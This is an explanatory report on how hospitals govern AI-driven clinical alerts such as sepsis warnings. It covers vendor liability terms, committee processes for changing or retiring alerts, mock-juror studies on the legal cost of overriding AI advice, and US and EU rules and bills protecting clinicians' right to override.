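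The available evidence doesn't show how many contracts still contain blanket hold-harmless clauses, because it comes from law firms' advice and not from a count of signed agreements. The advice suggests that vendors still try to limit their liability. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* says AI vendors may resist broad indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses). Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) urges hospitals to negotiate strong indemnity because AI can contribute to missed diagnoses and inappropriate care. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* recommends liability caps that reflect clinical risk instead of standard software terms, and warns that few agreements include proper monitoring requirements. These firms earn money from negotiating contracts, so they have a reason to emphasise the dangers.

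A cap on the vendor's liability can have much the same effect as a hold-harmless clause when the harm is serious. Suppose a faulty model contributes to a $5 million loss, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $300,000. The vendor then pays at most 6% of the loss, even if it accepts full responsibility. If the model came free with the EHR, the parties also need to agree which fees the cap refers to.

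### Buying and building

The best argument for a model bundled with the EHR is that many hospitals could not otherwise have one. The model already has access to the record, and its output appears where staff work. Epic's sepsis model carried no separate charge, at least in 2021. A model from another vendor needs a connection to the EHR that somebody has to maintain. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals also need staff to oversee AI tools and watch for declining performance.

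In 2024, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of those with more than 400. The gap was wider between independent hospitals (37%) and members of larger systems (86%). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this technology gap can become a gap in care. That is true if the tools help, but the most convincing benefits so far came from programmes that assigned nurses or pharmacists to respond to the tools' output. A small hospital that gets a free predictive score but lacks those staff may benefit little.

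Local testing is also harder for a small hospital, even one with skilled analysts, because it has few cases. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year, 70 of them have sepsis and the model flags 23 of those. The measured sensitivity is 33%, the same as in the Michigan study, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 22% to 45%. Michigan had 2,552 cases, which narrows the range to about 31% to 35%. A small hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, or ask the vendor for their results, but it would need several years of its own data to detect anything except a large failure.

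*A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) argues that Epic's dominance weakens its incentive to improve usability and that high switching costs keep smaller competitors out. The survey supports this only in part. In 2025, 68% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from companies other than their EHR vendor, so bundling has not kept competitors out. But EHR vendors have a stronger position in tools built into everyday EHR work. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied only on their EHR vendor, while 73% of those using it to help read medical images relied only on other sources.

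Hospitals that develop models themselves tend to have more resources. Members of hospital systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use self-developed predictive AI in 2025, after adjustment for other differences, and hospitals with high operating margins were 15 points more likely than other hospitals. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means modifying commercial models, so the 55% of users who chose that answer did not all build one from scratch. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with their own models were also more likely to test locally. Building a model may encourage testing, but the two may also go together because both require analysts.

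A hospital that develops its own AI tool has choices that a buyer may not get. Penda could rewrite its own prompt, and the San Diego team could build a filter for unfamiliar data into COMPOSER. A hospital that buys a fixed model can raise the model's threshold, but it can't add a filter like COMPOSER's unless the vendor provides one.

This control takes time and money, and a hospital can get partial control by adapting a model it buys. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained version 2 of Epic's model on its own records. According to Becker's Hospital Review, some hospitals saw benefits from Epic's earlier sepsis model after refining it, but this took at least a year. Even a hospital with its own model usually has to deliver the result through the vendor's EHR. COMPOSER's warnings reach San Diego's nurses as best practice advisories in Epic, so the team controls when the warnings appear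 but can use only the kinds of alert Epic offers.

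## Who can change an alert inside a hospital

A hospital can reword an alert, raise its threshold or send it to someone else, within the limits the vendor sets, but the doctor or nurse who receives the alert usually can't. They can dismiss it, and sometimes postpone it or leave a comment, but a lasting change needs the agreement of people who may never see the alert on a ward.

The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, gives a detailed account of this process at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of Mass General Brigham. Afifah Khan and Jeffrey Schnipper interviewed 22 people there for the study between September 2023 and March 2024. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts on the general medical wards, most of them doctors in training. The other seven help run the alerts: four members of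 specialty committees, two physicians who serve as clinical leads, and one member of the information systems team.

The interviews are good evidence of how the process works but weak evidence of how common any opinion is. They cover one hospital, and about 431 of the 453 people invited never replied. Those who did may have felt unusually strongly about alerts. All the information systems team's comments come from one person. The interviewer was an attending physician, which may have made junior doctors more guarded, and the questions concerned alerts in general, not just those driven by AI.

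### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor at Brigham thinks a sepsis alert fires too easily for patients with heart failure. A clinical lead for the doctor's hospital, who also treats patients, reviews the doctor's request to change it. The information systems team examines the request and takes it to the relevant specialty committee, such as nursing or medication safety. If the committee agrees, the team builds the change and usually runs it silently for a few weeks to a month before staff see it.

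Changing an alert can take months even if nobody is slow. The information systems informant described committees that meet monthly and then refer the question to another committee or to the chief medical officer's staff. A request that needs three monthly committees waits an average of about two weeks for each, or six weeks in all. A month of silent running brings the total to two and a half months, not counting the time to build the change. One unanswered question can add another month. The same informant said that just checking the alerts on contrast dye for scans against a new hospital policy had taken months.

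Some of the delay comes from requests that specify a pop-up without explaining the problem. Brigham's clinicians often ask for pop-ups because they don't know about the alternatives. When a cardiology group wanted a pop-up to reduce unnecessary heart monitoring, colleagues suggested putting guidance on the ordering screen instead. An interviewee in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline* wanted requesters to describe their problem and work out a solution with the designers instead of asking them to "build this alert". This conversation can be difficult at Brigham because, according to one clinical lead, the person who asked for the alert isn't there when the team designs it.

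The table combines Brigham's process with the deployments described earlier. Details differ between hospitals.

| What the clinician wants | What they can usually do alone | Who decides on anything more |
|---|---|---|
| To get past the alert now | Dismiss it, unless it is a hard stop | For a hard stop, whoever can lift the block |
| To deal with it later | Postpone it, if the hospital has built that option | The committee and the information systems team |
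| To report that it is wrong | Leave a comment or make a request | The people who review comments and requests |
| To stop false alarms for one patient | Correct the record, such as an outdated allergy | The committee, if the alert ignores the correction |
| To change the threshold, wording, recipient or pre-selected order | Make a request | The committee, then the information systems team |
| To retire the alert | Make a request | Usually the committee that approved it |

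Even the options in the middle column have limits. One Brigham doctor wanted to be able to minimise an alert and return to it later, which Ochsner's four-hour watch option partly allows. Another said that doctors sometimes send the pharmacy a note explaining why they are overriding an allergy warning, but the warning then appears again. A clinical lead said that comments were the only way users could say what was going right or wrong, and that most of them were very angry.

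Brigham's arrangement is not unusual. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, an older study of community sites, found that multidisciplinary committees made the final decisions at every site. Sites with more mature systems had several layers of committees.

### Why so few alerts disappear

Brigham's committee members said they were reluctant to add new alerts because there were already too many. But they described pressure from colleagues responsible for quality and safety, who worried much more about missed cases than about false alarms. One member said the balance leaned towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another was frustrated that colleagues favoured pop-ups because they didn't trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted.

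The same member said people feared a citation from the Joint Commission, the independent body that accredits most large US health systems, if a clinician missed something that a pop-up might have caught. An alert gives the hospital something to show an inspector, and it is cheaper than changing how people work. When staff at Brigham were not properly checking patients' medication lists, the hospital used an alert to enforce the checks instead of hiring and training pharmacy technicians to help.

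Khan and Schnipper cite an estimate that new drug alerts cost $252 to $518 each to create, plus 10 to 20% of that a year to maintain. The clinicians who answer them may bear the larger burden. An alert that fires 10,000 times a month and takes four seconds to dismiss uses about 133 hours of their time a year. If the committee's budget leaves out this time, a $500 alert looks inexpensive.

Once an alert exists, it is hard to remove. The information systems team meets monthly to review alerts with low acceptance, usually 1% or less, so an alert that clinicians dismiss 97% of the time would not normally be reviewed. The team takes some of the worst alerts to the committees that approved them, but the committees are often reluctant to give them up. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires zero to two a month. If only 200 were useless, removing them at two a month would take more than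 eight years.

The information systems informant considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. This standard is modest, but it falls within the range that published studies report. A low acceptance rate is a reason to investigate an alert, but it doesn't prove that the alert should be removed, since reviewers thought most overrides of the kidney warnings were mistakes. The informant acknowledged that the team had neglected to check after six months whether each alert was working.

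An alert keeps firing by default unless the committee retires it, and a member who proposes retiring it may be held responsible for the next missed case. A hospital could reverse this default by making each alert expire after a year unless the committee renews it. Useful alerts might then expire through neglect, so the hospital would have to exempt the few whose loss could quickly harm someone.

Two hospitals have tried milder versions of this idea. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital where people who proposed a new alert had to report on its value within three months of its introduction. The committee later added dashboards to continue the monitoring. NYU Langone in New York used to review alerts only as problems arose. Its committee can now send the department responsible for an alert an automated message with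 the alert's firing rate, and track whether anyone reviews it, according to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*. Both systems make alerts harder to forget, but neither removes an alert if nobody defends it.

### The case for central control

The simplest of several good arguments for central control is consistency. If each ward chose its own sepsis threshold, a patient could lose a flag by moving to another ward. Junior doctors rotate between services and nurses cover other wards, so they would have to remember what the absence of a flag meant on each one. A health system would also find it harder to tell whether an alert worked, because wards could be running different versions.

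The need for testing is another reason to have a team, rather than individual doctors, change alerts. Penda's pop-ups could set off further pop-ups, and a faulty alert elsewhere prompted physicians to act before pharmacists had done their part. A doctor who adjusts one rule is unlikely to foresee such effects, especially in an EHR that one of Brigham's clinical leads called "bloated" with rules. A team has a better chance of catching them if it runs the change silently, without showing the alerts to clinicians.

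Outside bodies also hold the hospital responsible for the overall result. Medicare scores a hospital on its sepsis care, regardless of which doctor switched off the reminder. The Joint Commission's new AI certification, described below, requires a health system made up of several organisations to have a single entity that manages and governs its AI, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Hackensack Meridian, the first system to earn the certificate, has 18 hospitals.

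These reasons still allow a hospital to make some small adjustments without waiting for a large committee. *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* describes alerts based on cancer patients' answers to questionnaires. A committee that included clinicians, administrators and software developers met monthly to approve significant changes. Smaller work groups, one for each questionnaire, met more often to set the alert criteria and adjust the thresholds. A hospital could divide decisions about a sepsis alert in the same way. A committee would set limits for the threshold, and a group of ward nurses and physicians would adjust it within those limits.

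### Personal alert settings

Some of Brigham's clinicians wanted more direct control. One doctor wanted to see only the alerts they had found useful in their own practice, and to choose the formula behind a warning about the QT interval. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which is measured on a heart tracing, and that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Doctors use a formula to correct the interval for heart rate, and this doctor preferred Framingham's to Bazett's.

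At 100 beats a minute, a measured QT interval of 360 milliseconds becomes about 465 with Bazett's formula and 422 with Framingham's, so an alert set at 450 would fire only with Bazett's. If each doctor chose the formula, one could be warned that a drug was unsafe while another treating the same patient was not. A doctor may well be right that Bazett's formula produces too many false alarms at fast heart rates, but that is a reason for the hospital to change the formula for everyone, because a personal setting would leave colleagues with the worse one.

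Letting clinicians switch off alerts altogether is riskier. Those who usually dismiss a kidney warning are the most likely to switch it off, and they would then miss the few they might have read. Suppose 30% of doctors turn off a warning about a dangerous drug combination, and they write 30% of the relevant orders. About 30% of those patients would then lose the warning because of which doctor was on duty. A pharmacist could still protect them, but only if someone had arranged for the pharmacist to keep receiving the warning.

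Letting doctors change their own alert settings does less damage when the alert is only a reminder. A doctor who hides a prompt to record a patient's weight might delay a dose calculation, but a nurse can enter the weight. Postponing an alert is safer than hiding it because the alert comes back. Postponement would suit a reminder such as one for the blood-clot assessment that doctors in London usually skipped on ward rounds, but not a warning about a drug that the doctor is about to order.

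The better proposal is to adjust alerts for individual patients. Khan and Schnipper give the example of a patient with severe heart failure whose blood pressure is always around 90/50. A sepsis alert may flag this as a sign of shock at every check. They suggest that a clinician could change the blood pressure threshold for that patient indefinitely. The whole team would get fewer false alarms, and the new threshold would account for the patient's usual blood pressure, which the alert's rules had left out.

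An indefinite change would be unwise, though, because people whose blood pressure is usually low can also get sepsis. The alert should still fire if the pressure drops well below the patient's usual level, and the setting should be visible to colleagues and expire at discharge. With those safeguards, a patient-level setting avoids most of the objections to clinicians' personal settings. It doesn't depend on who is on duty, and a hospital can test the option once before offering it to everyone.

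Khan and Schnipper also suggest adjusting alerts to a clinician's expertise. A heart specialist probably needs fewer basic warnings about heart drugs. But the hospital would have to decide who counts as an expert in what, and seniority alone is an unreliable guide.

### Where frontline staff gained influence

A nurse at UC Davis Health in California used her union contract to question the BioButton, a small monitoring sensor worn on the chest, before the hospital introduced it. In the launch announcement, its maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), described a "transformational program" for patients in the bone marrow transplant and cancer services. The device could measure heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature and other signs up to once a minute. Software notified staff when it found changes that might mean a patient was getting worse.

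Melissa Beebe, a nurse in the unit and a union representative, told Scientific American that she asked hospital leaders for a formal discussion before the rollout, as the contract allowed. Nurses wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to an alert and whether the device worked on different body types. Beebe said they got few clear answers and leaders seemed to see them as resistant to technology. Nurses were told that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that heart rate, breathing and temperature change late in that kind of stroke. The device did not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient.

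The hospital went ahead anyway. Beebe found the BioButton's alerts vague and often followed them up without finding anything wrong. She said the hospital stopped using the device after about a year because nurses were noticing deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than it did. UC Davis Health said it had piloted the device alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

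These explanations are compatible, and neither shows that the nurses' objections changed the decision. Under the contract, Beebe could ask questions but had no veto and no control over the alerts' settings. The comparison with existing monitors may have mattered more. The device may still be useful elsewhere. BioIntelliSense's chief executive told Fortune (2024) that it was a huge advance over nurses measuring vital signs every few hours. That argument is stronger on an ordinary ward than on one where staff already watch patients closely.

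Staff may have more influence when they help choose the problem an AI tool addresses. Mount Sinai in New York lets any employee propose a tool. A wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts which patients are likely to develop bedsores, and she now trains her colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, the hospital's chief digital transformation officer and a former bedside nurse, told Scientific American that many staff use the tool, partly because of her enthusiasm. Wide use doesn't mean that fewer patients get bedsores, but a nurse who treats them is well placed to judge whether a warning would be useful.

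Even institutions with strong technical teams can overlook nurses. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, said he staffed his data-science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now recommends asking nurses first, and believing the nurse if a nurse and a doctor disagree.

At Ochsner Health System, anyone can submit an idea for changing the sepsis tools, but four leads make the final decision. Ochsner first tried its patient lists and checklist at a single community hospital in 2021. For about two weeks, the project team held a daily 15-minute video call where staff could ask questions and report obstacles. The team made adjustments and held the calls less often as it extended the tools to other sites. Staff can raise problems much sooner in a daily call than through a monthly committee, but the calls lasted only while the tools were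 new. Alert fatigue may take months to appear, so staff also need a way to report problems after the launch.

### What national guidance says about users

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), gives frontline staff a limited role. CHAI brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance says that a hospital's AI governance team "could include" people who reflect the needs of those affected, such as staff, providers and patients. Otherwise, it mostly describes users as people to be trained. It calls for clear feedback channels between vendors and whoever monitors a tool, but not for a similar channel through which a ward nurse could get an alert threshold changed. Staff could still report harm or a near miss, since the guidance says hospitals should record AI problems in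 their incident systems. Those systems are poorly suited to complaints about an alert that is merely useless.

Later guidance from CHAI (2026) goes further. Its governance playbooks, released in May, draw on more than 150 people who work on health AI. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who took part, says in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the work led to nurses being named explicitly among those who should be represented. He wants users to be involved throughout a tool's life, including in decisions about whether to keep it. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide presentation on the playbooks, recommends designing deployment with users, opening a channel for concerns and setting criteria for retiring a tool. If Brigham followed this advice, users would help review old alerts, which they do not do now.

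The presentation also includes a method for rating a tool's risk, but one part of it could miss a de facto directive. The method rates a tool as low risk on human oversight if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts. The sepsis flag at Hart's hospital might get this rating because a nurse examined the patient first, but the rating would not reflect the pressure on him to comply. A hospital using this method should also ask what happens to a reviewer who disagrees.

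In June 2026, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, which gives hospitals a new incentive to take governance seriously. CHAI says its playbooks directly informed the certification, which covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It applies to organisations rather than individual tools, so a certificate doesn't mean that anyone outside the hospital has approved a particular alert. Certification could still counter the fear of citation that Brigham's committee member described if surveyors asked how many useless alerts a hospital had retired, as well as whether it had an alert for each known risk.

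## The cost of overriding: liability, discipline and regulation

A doctor or nurse who can't change an alert can usually still reject it, but may have to answer for doing so. The EHR logs the refusal. The hospital may ask for a written reason, or label the button for refusing as a breach of protocol, as Ochsner does. A quality team may review the case, particularly if it counts towards a measure such as SEP-1, and a manager may treat the decision as misconduct. If the patient is harmed, the log may be used in court. Accepting the advice also leaves a record, but clinicians seldom have to explain why they accepted it.

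It is unclear how often hospitals discipline staff for overriding software. MeriTalk reports that Senator Edward Markey said at a hearing that nurses tell him they can't override decision software without permission. Liz Ortega, a legislator who wrote a California bill on the subject, said that employers pressure health workers to defer to AI. Both were promoting legislation, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation.

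### Two hospitalists on the same record

The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* sets out opposing views from two hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients. Dr Patel, of Springfield Clinic in Illinois, describes seeing a sepsis banner before examining the patient, and then wondering why the alert had fired instead of what might be wrong. Patel feels subtle pressure to act on alerts or else "justify inaction", and has seen doctors start antibiotics because an alert suggested infection, although the clinical picture didn't clearly support it. Nobody would call these decisions errors afterwards, because each is defensible and properly documented.

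Dr Brodkin, of the staffing company Sound Physicians, replies that doctors without alerts make mistakes too, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. Spotting a deteriorating patient used to depend on individual vigilance. Alerts also record when a possible concern arose, which Brodkin values because it brings accountability and lets hospitals learn from past cases.

Both doctors are giving opinions, without data on how often alerts lead to needless treatment or prevent a missed diagnosis. But both effects are plausible, and the balance between them depends partly on which decisions the hospital reviews. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 15 of them correct. One treats all 100 patients. The other examines them and treats 30, including 14 of the 15 with sepsis. If the hospital reviews only missed cases, it will find one mistake by the second doctor and none by the first,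 even though the first treated 85 patients needlessly and the second 16.

A hospital could correct this imbalance by reviewing a sample of accepted alerts as well as overrides. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes a related proposal for AI that helps diagnose blood cancer. Doctors would have to explicitly confirm a recommendation before it entered the medical record, and the interface would make it easy to disagree.

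### What mock jurors think of an override

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether rejecting AI advice makes a doctor look more blameworthy. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

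Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of a jury.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
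|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other statistics fit 6.07.)

In the first two rows, the patient gets the same dose and comes to harm, but in 2020 the doctor who rejected the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than the one who followed it. The two doctors who gave the high dose were also 1.22 points apart. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised the score by only 0.68 points. These participants therefore put more weight on whether the doctor agreed with the AI than on whether the treatment was standard.

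The penalty for disagreeing was much smaller in the later US sample, at 0.42 points for either dose. The question's wording was slightly different and the participants came from a different survey panel, so it isn't clear that attitudes had changed. In all four samples, the doctor who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating. German physicians rated that doctor 0.72 points below one who accepted it, so medical training did not remove the penalty. These physicians all came from four university hospitals, however, and may not be typical.

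Hart's refusal resembles the lowest-rated combination, since he declined to give the standard treatment that the protocol called for. But a jury would also hear about the patient's dialysis catheter, which he could cite to justify his refusal. Only one average rating, from 2020, fell below the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings don't mean that participants would have found most of these doctors liable.

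The doctor's decision led to harm in every version of the story, because a malpractice case requires an injury. Juries therefore don't see the overrides that spared patients a harmful treatment. Similarly, the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model applies only when a decision-maker departs from the advice and turns out to be wrong. Clinicians may therefore worry mainly about their wrong overrides, even if nine in ten are right.

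A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* found a similar penalty in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned its error rates.

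In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when it had found the bleed. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were told the AI's error rates. For example, when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling them how often its negative results were wrong lowered the share from a half to a third. A radiologist's defence may therefore depend on performance data that the vendor or hospital holds.

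The penalty applies to each missed case, so a good AI tool could still reduce a radiologist's total liability. Suppose a radiologist without AI misses 100 bleeds over a career, every patient sues, and juries decide as these participants did. The radiologist loses 56 cases. If an AI flags all 100 bleeds and the radiologist still misses some, 75% of those patients win, so the radiologist loses fewer cases overall if the AI prevents at least 26 of the misses. But for any one flagged scan, reporting a bleed is legally safer than dismissing the flag, even if the radiologist doubts the bleed is there.

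How a hospital organises the work may also affect the penalty. Penn State describes a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again about a missed brain bleed. The AI flagged the bleed but the radiologist missed it, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, lists 282 participants. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed the radiologist when the radiologist read the scan once, with AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

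A second reading takes time, and the radiologist may not control the schedule. A hospital that allows time for only one reading therefore saves money but leaves the radiologist in a weaker position if something goes wrong.

Verdicts in real cases would be better evidence than any of these experiments, but most malpractice claims settle, so verdicts are a poor sample. Tobia and colleagues argue that expected verdicts still influence settlements. They acknowledge that, unlike jurors, their participants did not hear from opposing expert witnesses. The experiments are therefore better evidence that disagreeing with AI can look bad than evidence of how often it would change a verdict.

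The law may also change as AI improves. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI to confirm a judgement is the safest course for now. She thinks jurors may eventually consider it reasonable to follow AI advice even when it departs from standard care. Rejecting that advice would then be harder to defend.

### Who answers for settings the clinician did not choose

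A clinician can be sued over a decision that the vendor and hospital made difficult to avoid. The vendor built the model, and the hospital chose the threshold and wrote the protocol. Unions argue that this makes the clinician a scapegoat. National Nurses United says in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that developers and hospitals should not be able to defend themselves by blaming the health worker who used the tool.

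This defence relies on a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between someone's mistake and the harm. A vendor could argue that its model was wrong but the nurse should have overridden it, so the nurse's failure to do so caused the injury. California's AB 2575 would have banned this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026.

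The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) notes that state law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The veto still leaves hospitals room to try to blame the clinician for not overruling the system.

The reply to the unions is that professional judgement has to remain the clinician's responsibility, which Brodkin says can't be delegated to an algorithm. One psychiatrist in the interview study said that if a doctor simply trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A practical reason for this view is that the clinician may be the only person who has examined the patient, and would have less reason to look for a catheter if they bore no responsibility for the result.

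This reply doesn't justify excusing everyone else. AB 2575 would have stopped vendors and hospitals from escaping liability completely, but it would not have excused a careless clinician. A court could still have held the nurse responsible for a poor examination, the hospital for a reckless threshold and the vendor for a faulty model. This division would match responsibility to control better than the hold-harmless clauses that Koppel and Kreda criticised. Not all clinicians' organisations supported the bill. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, joined hospitals and insurers in opposing the April version, which also contained long disclosure requirements.

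### What regulators count as advice

Decision-support software is exempt from US device regulation only if it meets several conditions. One is that its maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that fails this test can still reach hospitals, but, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA regulates it as a device.

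The FDA recommends that software meet the test by identifying, in the software itself or its labelling, its intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. The labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

Under its January 2026 revision, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, provided the software meets the other conditions, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports. Previously, exempt software could offer only a list of treatment recommendations. A doctor can choose from a list without rejecting the software's advice, but choosing anything other than a single recommendation is an override.

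The agency remains stricter about urgent decisions. Covington (2026), another law firm, says the revision moved this limit into the independent-review test because a clinician may have no time for such a review. The FDA did not define which decisions are time-critical, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* says the acceptable time frame is unclear. It cites the agency's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which would need review before sale. A sepsis alert that predicts deterioration within hours seems more likely to be regulated than not.

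The independent-review test covers what the maker intends and discloses. It doesn't cover the hospital's threshold, whether an order comes pre-selected, the label on a refusal button, or whether a nurse has time to read the explanation. Even a perfect explanation would not have solved Hart's problem, because he already had a good reason to doubt the advice but lacked the authority to settle the matter.

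Federal rules on EHR disclosure address the narrower problem that users often know little about how a model works. From January 2025, a certification rule, HTI-1, required EHR vendors to let users see information about the predictive models they supplied, including their purpose, inputs, testing and known risks. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements. Information about a model can help a hospital choose a threshold or a clinician defend an override, but the rule did not specify which threshold or default hospitals should use.

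The April version of AB 2575 would have put a similar duty on hospitals and clinics, requiring them to notify staff at least 90 days before using a new tool. The notice would have had to explain the tool's intended role in decisions and staff's right to override it. This comes closer to regulating how a hospital presents a refusal, but the summary of the final bill doesn't mention these disclosures.

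The European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires continuing human oversight, as Gitau notes. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise automation bias and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that let a protocol overrule the nurse responsible for checking an alert would have trouble arguing that the nurse had the necessary authority.

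These duties don't prescribe a threshold or the wording of an alert, although an interface that made overriding impossible would be hard to reconcile with them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that a new law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies mainly to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

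### Laws and contracts that protect an override

Lawmakers and unions have also tried to lower the personal cost of refusing advice. The table compares four attempts from 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Outcome | What it protects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act, US Senate | Introduced in October 2025 | The right to override, and freedom from punishment for doing so | Federal health and labour departments, with fines |
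| AB 1979, California | Signed in September 2026 | The ability to use independent professional judgement | Includes action by professional licensing boards |
| AB 2575, California | Vetoed in September 2026 | Freedom from retaliation | State Labor Commissioner |
| New York City nurses' contracts | Ratified in February 2026 | Safeguards against AI | Usually union grievances and arbitration |

The most detailed bill is the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which Markey introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would require employers to let health professionals override an output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. It covers algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as learned models, so a nurse would not need to know which kind had produced an alert. Employers could not respond to a proper override with discipline, a worse schedule or a poor performance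 review. The labour department could fine them up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeat violation.

The bill would also restrict the use of the override log. A hospital could not share data that identified an individual's overrides, so it would be difficult to run a ranking like Penda's if it counted overrides by name. The hospital could still study how well the AI performed. But the ban has an exception for malpractice cases, so a plaintiff could still use the log in court against a clinician who was protected from discipline.

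This bill comes closest of the proposals in the table to addressing an alert's settings. It would require each employer to have a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would meet at least quarterly, advise on policy and suggest improvements. It could point out a bad threshold or a misleading refusal button, but the hospital would only have to review its suggestions.

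One weakness is that the bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the software's output. Hart's alert only raised a flag, and the instruction to give fluids came from a protocol and a supervisor. A hospital could argue that a nurse in his position had disobeyed the protocol, not the software. The bill's separate ban on substituting AI outputs for professional judgement might help the nurse, but a clearer rule would also cover protocols that an alert triggers. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists the bill's last action as a reading in the Senate on 9 October 2025.

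California's AB 1979 is less specific but has become law. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when decision support informs care. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that it also bars providers from using AI for work legally reserved for licensed professionals and takes effect in January.

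Professional boards are partly responsible for enforcing AB 1979. According to CalMatters, physicians who violate it fall under the state's medical boards, and the appropriate licensing board can ask a court for an injunction. The law's effect will depend largely on what counts as a reasonable step. A board could decide that a hospital must offer a neutral refusal option or a quick way to pause a protocol, but the phrase doesn't require either. A hospital might argue that a written policy and an hour's training are enough.

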